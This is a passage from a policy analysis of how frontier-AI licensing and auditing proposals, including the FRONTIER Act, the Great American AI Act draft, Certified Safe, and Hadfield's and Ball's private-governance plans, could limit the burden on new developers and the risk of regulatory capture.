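Congress could decide how much a US license would burden new American developers, although the license couldn't control what a developer in Beijing publishes. Supporters of oversight have proposed several ways to limit the burden on new developers, and recent bills use some of them. No government has yet tried any of them in a license for frontier models.

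### Exemptions and duties that grow with a company

The simplest design exempts small developers and adds duties as they grow. This addresses the complaint that a fixed cost takes a larger share of an entrant's budget than an incumbent's. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) is a detailed example, although it would not license developers. It covers only companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and sorts them by size.

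| Tier | Size over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, pay a fee and hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also retain a government-licensed auditor, which reports at least every six months |

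Because the size tests cover three years, the top tier begins at an average of about $1.7 billion in revenue and $3.3 billion in spending a year. A company that large is hardly a new entrant, so the heaviest duties would fall almost entirely on incumbents.

Exemptions can fail when their thresholds become outdated. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but never lower them, and requires a review at least every two years. These rules protect small developers as computation gets cheaper, but they could leave dangerous models uncovered. *Certified Safe*, the 2024 plan for approval regulation, estimated that matching the abilities of a model at the 10²⁶ threshold cost over $150 million at the time and would cost $1 million by 2028. If the cost of matching 2026 models fell at a similar rate, a size exemption would eventually apply to developers who could do serious harm.

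### An independent licensing body with expert staff

Exemptions don't stop incumbents from influencing the licensing agency. To prevent capture, reformers propose an independent agency with its own funding and technical staff, and limits on people moving between the agency and the companies it regulates. In-house expertise would make the agency less reliant on what the leading labs say about their models.

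*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues for building this expertise in the federal government now. Bullock thinks AI may require serious federal intervention within ten years, possibly within two, and that an agency can't learn to manage complex regulation in a few months. States have far fewer experts and less money. New firms could benefit too, because an experienced tester might need less time to understand an unfamiliar model.

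The first step Congress considered was the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It would have put CAISI in charge of the new system with $100 million a year from 2027 through 2029, plus fees from auditors and large developers. CAISI could also have paid technical experts more than the normal federal pay scale allows, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office. But at the $2 million a year assumed earlier for an experienced frontier researcher, $100 million would hire only 50 people. The FAA's aircraft certification service employs more than 1,400, according to *Certified Safe*.

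Fees can provide steadier funding than yearly votes in Congress, but they make the agency depend on the companies that pay them. In 2024 the FDA got $2.4 billion of its $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety from industry fees. Congress could reduce the burden on new firms by setting fees as a share of revenue. At 0.03%, a company with $60 billion in revenue would pay $18 million, and one with $100 million would pay $30,000. The FRONTIER Act requires registration fees that cover the program's costs, but it doesn't require them to rise with revenue.

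A long waiting period before an agency official may join a lab makes favoritism less tempting, but it also makes the job less attractive to the experts the agency needs. An agency that hired nobody from the labs would have trouble judging the labs' evidence.

It has become harder to make a regulator formally independent since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, and the FRONTIER Act wouldn't create one. A new Under Secretary for AI Security, appointed by the commerce secretary, would license auditors and write most of the rules. The bill also omits the $100 million a year and the special pay for experts that were in the June draft.

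### Deadlines, published criteria and appeals

A review deadline limits how long a new firm must survive without revenue. Published criteria let the firm prepare before it applies, and an appeal gives it a remedy if officials ignore those criteria. Of the three, published criteria have the best evidence. Stern found that medical device reviews became shorter once the FDA published objective guidelines.

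Deadlines are harder to design because the law must specify what happens when the agency misses one. Automatic approval could let a dangerous model reach the market because an office was short of staff, while a deadline that ends in automatic refusal doesn't help the applicant. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA 60 days to block a new drug. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the sedative thalidomide, kept it off the US market by repeatedly asking for more data, and each request restarted the 60 days. The drug caused severe birth defects abroad, and in 1962 Congress gave the agency 180 days. A careless or captured agency could use the same tactic to delay a safe product. One compromise would let an applicant sell to a limited group of customers if the review ran late.

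The FRONTIER Act sets deadlines for emergency orders, which would let the commerce secretary stop a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The secretary has the burden of justifying the order. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding. But no court can review a provisional order until the final one is issued, unless the developer claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. A startup that spends $50 million a month could therefore spend $75 million before a judge considered its case.

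The bill also makes these orders the only way federal officials may restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out some improvised restrictions, but it might not have prevented the order against Fable 5, because officials could have cited a different danger, such as foreign military use.

### "Certified Safe" and help with testing costs

*Certified Safe* bases its plan on how the FAA approves aircraft designs. A company would need a Training Authorization before training a model above a large compute threshold. The authorization would set out the model's details, a timetable and agreed security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The developer would run the experiments, and the regulator would verify the results. A model that passed would get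 a document stating how it could be deployed and which safety measures had to continue.

The plan acknowledges that smaller companies might be unable to afford this and that companies the regulator already knows might get faster approvals. It calls the burden on small and new companies a "shallow challenge" that subsidies and extra help from the regulator can solve. Fees from larger applicants could pay for the subsidies.

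A subsidy could cover the fixed cost of a license, but in the earlier worked example, waiting for the license cost more than that for any entrant rich enough to train a frontier model. Extra help from officials could shorten the wait if the agency had staff to spare.

Other parts of the plan could favor incumbents. To save on staff, the regulator might obtain automated tests from "more trusted developers", which would probably be the leading labs. It could also set lighter requirements for less risky models, judging risk partly by a company's history, which a new firm lacks. The regulator could instead give new firms the same tests for free and judge them by their models' results.

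Public testing facilities could help new firms without requiring the government to decide which ones deserve a subsidy. The Great American AI Act draft included a testing program at national laboratories and computing resources that small companies could use. Companies would still have to wait for free testing unless the program had enough machines and staff for everyone.

### Private auditors under public supervision

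Some reformers want the government to license private organizations to check developers, instead of doing all the checking itself. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, developed a version called regulatory markets with Anthropic's Jack Clark. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes how it would work. The government would set an outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than it is without AI. Several licensed companies, which Hadfield calls regulatory service providers, would work out the tests and safeguards to achieve it. Each AI developer would have to hire one of these companies and stay in good standing.

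The providers would compete to find cheaper and better methods, so a new firm could avoid an expensive provider. FINRA, by contrast, is the only body of its kind for American brokerages. The government would revoke the license of any provider whose methods failed to achieve the required outcome, and that provider would lose all its customers. Hadfield says regulatory markets would also need conflict-of-interest rules, enough customers to support competition, and a way for developers to take their data with them when they switch providers.

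Hadfield accepts that private regulators could be captured, but thinks the risk is "probably not higher and may well be lower" than with public ones, because private regulators would depend less on politicians for money and could afford better experts. She offers no data for this comparison, and she acknowledges that the system depends on the government's ability to supervise the private regulators.

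Hadfield also supports a simpler registry for frontier models. Developers would confidentially tell the government how they trained a model, what tests they ran and what risks they knew of, without having to meet a safety standard. Commercial customers would face penalties for buying an unregistered model. Registering would cost entrants little, but Hadfield also wants officials to be able to suspend a registration if they discover a serious danger, which would bring the registry closer to a license.

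Dean Ball proposed a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, before he worked at the White House or OpenAI. A government commission would license private bodies with technical expertise and independence from industry. A developer that joined one would have to meet its standards and undergo an annual audit. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the model could not sue the developer for damages under tort law. The protection wouldn't cover recklessness, deceit, gross negligence or harm from the developer's own use of the model.

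Ball argues that phone companies aren't liable when customers use a phone to commit fraud, and that AI will be a similarly basic technology. He would let different private bodies certify developers in different parts of the industry, including one for open-weight models. If the commission found that a body had been negligent, it could revoke that body's license, and every developer the body had certified would lose protection. This threat is meant to keep developers from choosing the most lenient body.

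An entrant could legally stay outside Ball's system and release its model without permission. But Ball expects certification to help companies sell to corporate customers, especially in regulated industries. If those customers refused to buy uncertified models, entrants would have little choice but to join.

The protection from lawsuits would also favor incumbents. Ball observes that people tend to sue whichever company has the most money, so protection is worth more to Anthropic than to a startup with few assets. Rogers's study of medical devices suggested that the threat of lawsuits made large manufacturers improve safety, and Ball's proposal would remove part of that threat. Ball also offers weaker versions, such as limiting protection to incidents with less than $500 million in property damage.

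### What the two bills would do

The Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act both put licensed private auditors, called independent verification organizations, into a mandatory system. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, describes the FRONTIER Act as part of the Great American AI Act's framework. The House received the FRONTIER Act on 23 July and sent it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

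| Question | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses the auditors? | CAISI | Under Secretary for AI Security |
| Which developers must use them? | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Very large developers only |
| How often do they report? | Every six months, according to ConductAtlas | At least every six months |
| What about smaller developers? | Less demanding transparency duties | Large developers need a yearly audit, but the auditor needs no license |
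| Who gets protection from lawsuits? | Licensed auditors | Licensed auditors, except for willful misconduct |

Neither bill requires a developer to get a license or wait for an auditor's approval before releasing a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model until it has registered and paid the fee, but the bill does not let officials reject a registration because they consider the model unsafe. Unlike Ball's plan, both bills leave developers open to lawsuits.

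### Would competing auditors grow lenient?

Competition could lower auditors' prices, but it could also make auditors too lenient. Bullock predicts a "race to the bottom" under Illinois's law, because developers choose and pay their auditors and will prefer those that cause the least trouble. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate the mortgage securities the banks were selling, and many securities with the highest rating later failed.

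Bullock thinks federal rules on auditors' independence and minimum standards could keep auditors from being lenient. Ball would not give his commission broad power to write rules because he fears that it would expand its own role and that politicians would interfere. Both risks are real, and rules that prevent leniency could also make audits more expensive for new firms.

The FRONTIER Act has some good protections against lenient audits. Licensed auditors must send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for a softer draft first. An auditor can lose its license if a model it checked turns out not to be safe enough. But auditors would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, which removes one reason to be careful. The developer must answer an auditor's recommendations within 14 days, but no clause expressly requires it to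 carry them out. Bullock criticized the June draft for a similar weakness.

Frontier AI may also have too few developers for the competition Hadfield proposes among auditors to work well. If eight very large developers hired four auditors, each auditor would have two clients on average and could lose half its income by offending one. A regulator could assign auditors and pay them from a common fund, but Hadfield, Ball and the FRONTIER Act all let developers choose their auditors.

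Licensing auditors could create a second group of incumbents. Under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant must prove its independence from the AI industry, and officials must find every part of its plan adequate. Few organizations have enough AI experts to pass. The first to pass would gain experience and a relationship with the agency, as established drugmakers have with the FDA. In accounting, four firms audit most large American public companies, and a regulator would hesitate to close one because its clients would have few alternatives. Ball's plan might have the same problem, since revoking one auditor's license could strip several leading labs of legal protection at once.

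Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal, supports the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, to report yearly on barriers facing new auditors. It also lets developers in the middle tier use unlicensed auditors, which should help new auditors gain experience before they apply for a license.

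### One entrant under two designs

Suppose an entrant spends $50 million a month and has spent $1.2 billion over the past three years. In the FRONTIER Act case, it has trained a model with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, and a little more revenue would move it into the middle tier. In the *Certified Safe* case, suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and the entrant can choose a training run just below or just above it.

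The table uses the earlier estimates of $800,000 a year for light disclosure duties and $5 million for heavier ones, and adds an assumed $2 million for an audit. Approval is assumed to cost $20 million and to take one month before training and another before release.

| Design | Entrant's position | Compliance cost in a year | Spending during the wait | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | $45 million in revenue over three years | $0.8 million | None | An emergency order |
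| FRONTIER Act | $55 million in revenue over three years | $7 million, plus the registration fee | None | An emergency order and criticism in the audit |
| *Certified Safe* | 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations | None | None | A later change in the threshold |
| *Certified Safe* | 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations | $20 million | $100 million | Refusal at either stage |

Crossing the threshold costs this entrant about 1% of its yearly spending under the FRONTIER Act and 20% under *Certified Safe*. Some of the $100 million would pay for useful research during the wait, so the loss would be smaller than that. A full subsidy for compliance would not cover any of the $100 million.

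The risk of refusal could cost a new firm even more. If a model would be worth $1 billion once approved, an 80% chance of approval lowers its expected value by $200 million. Clear criteria that raised the chance to 95% would cut that loss to $50 million, which would help this firm more than a free license.

The entrant could also avoid approval by training the smaller model. That would be cheap and legal, but it might leave the company permanently behind competitors that train much larger ones. A threshold nearer to the largest models would let the entrant grow further before it had to choose between seeking approval and staying small, but it would also leave more models unchecked.

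### Antitrust enforcement beside safety rules

Antitrust law can address problems that a safety agency isn't meant to handle. Officials could stop a leading lab from buying a promising rival, or challenge a cloud company that refused to rent chips to a rival to protect its own models. *Certified Safe* notes that the Justice Department had cleared the way for inquiries into OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia by 2024. If licensing reduced the number of developers, this kind of enforcement would matter more.

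Antitrust cases often take years, while an entrant waiting for a license may have money for only a few months. US courts also generally protect companies' right to lobby for laws that harm their competitors, so antitrust law would rarely punish the lobbying that Ng and LeCun describe. In some regulated industries, courts have ruled that the regulation displaces antitrust law. Congress could prevent that by stating in the licensing law that antitrust law still applies.

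Safety work sometimes requires competitors to cooperate, for example by sharing information about a new attack. Ball points out that such sharing can create antitrust risk and suggests having a government or private body act as an intermediary. That body would also need to give the information to entrants, or the cooperation would become another advantage for the leading labs.

### Why capture is the hardest part to remove

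| Design | What it can remove | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Size exemptions | Most direct costs for small entrants | Costs for challengers that grow past the line |
| Deadlines, published criteria and appeals | Much of the delay and uncertainty | Slow first reviews and an agency's power to ask for more data |
| Subsidies and public testing | Fees and testing costs | The cost of waiting |
| Competing private auditors | Dependence on one slow examiner | Lenient auditors and barriers to becoming one |
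| Antitrust enforcement | Some mergers and exclusionary conduct | Lobbying and burdens created by the license itself |
| Independent licensing body | Some political and industry pressure | Dependence on the industry's knowledge |

A captured agency could weaken all the other protections. Its officials could set the thresholds, decide what counts as adequate evidence, and choose who may audit. Hiring private auditors moves much of the daily work out of the agency, but companies can still lobby the officials who license those auditors. If they succeed, the auditors may demand tests that only the leading labs can easily pass, or overlook the leading labs' failures.

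Incumbents could gain this influence without bribing or even lobbying anyone. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to explain how they follow "widely-accepted" industry practices, which will mostly be those of the leading labs. An official who makes those practices mandatory might sincerely believe they are the safest choice, and might be right. Even if the agency replaced its staff, it could still depend on the same companies for knowledge.

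Congress could make favoritism easier to detect by requiring the licensing agency to publish how long each application took, why it chose each test, and which companies helped write the test. But some tests for dangerous abilities would have to stay secret, and established companies could still influence those tests without their competitors knowing.
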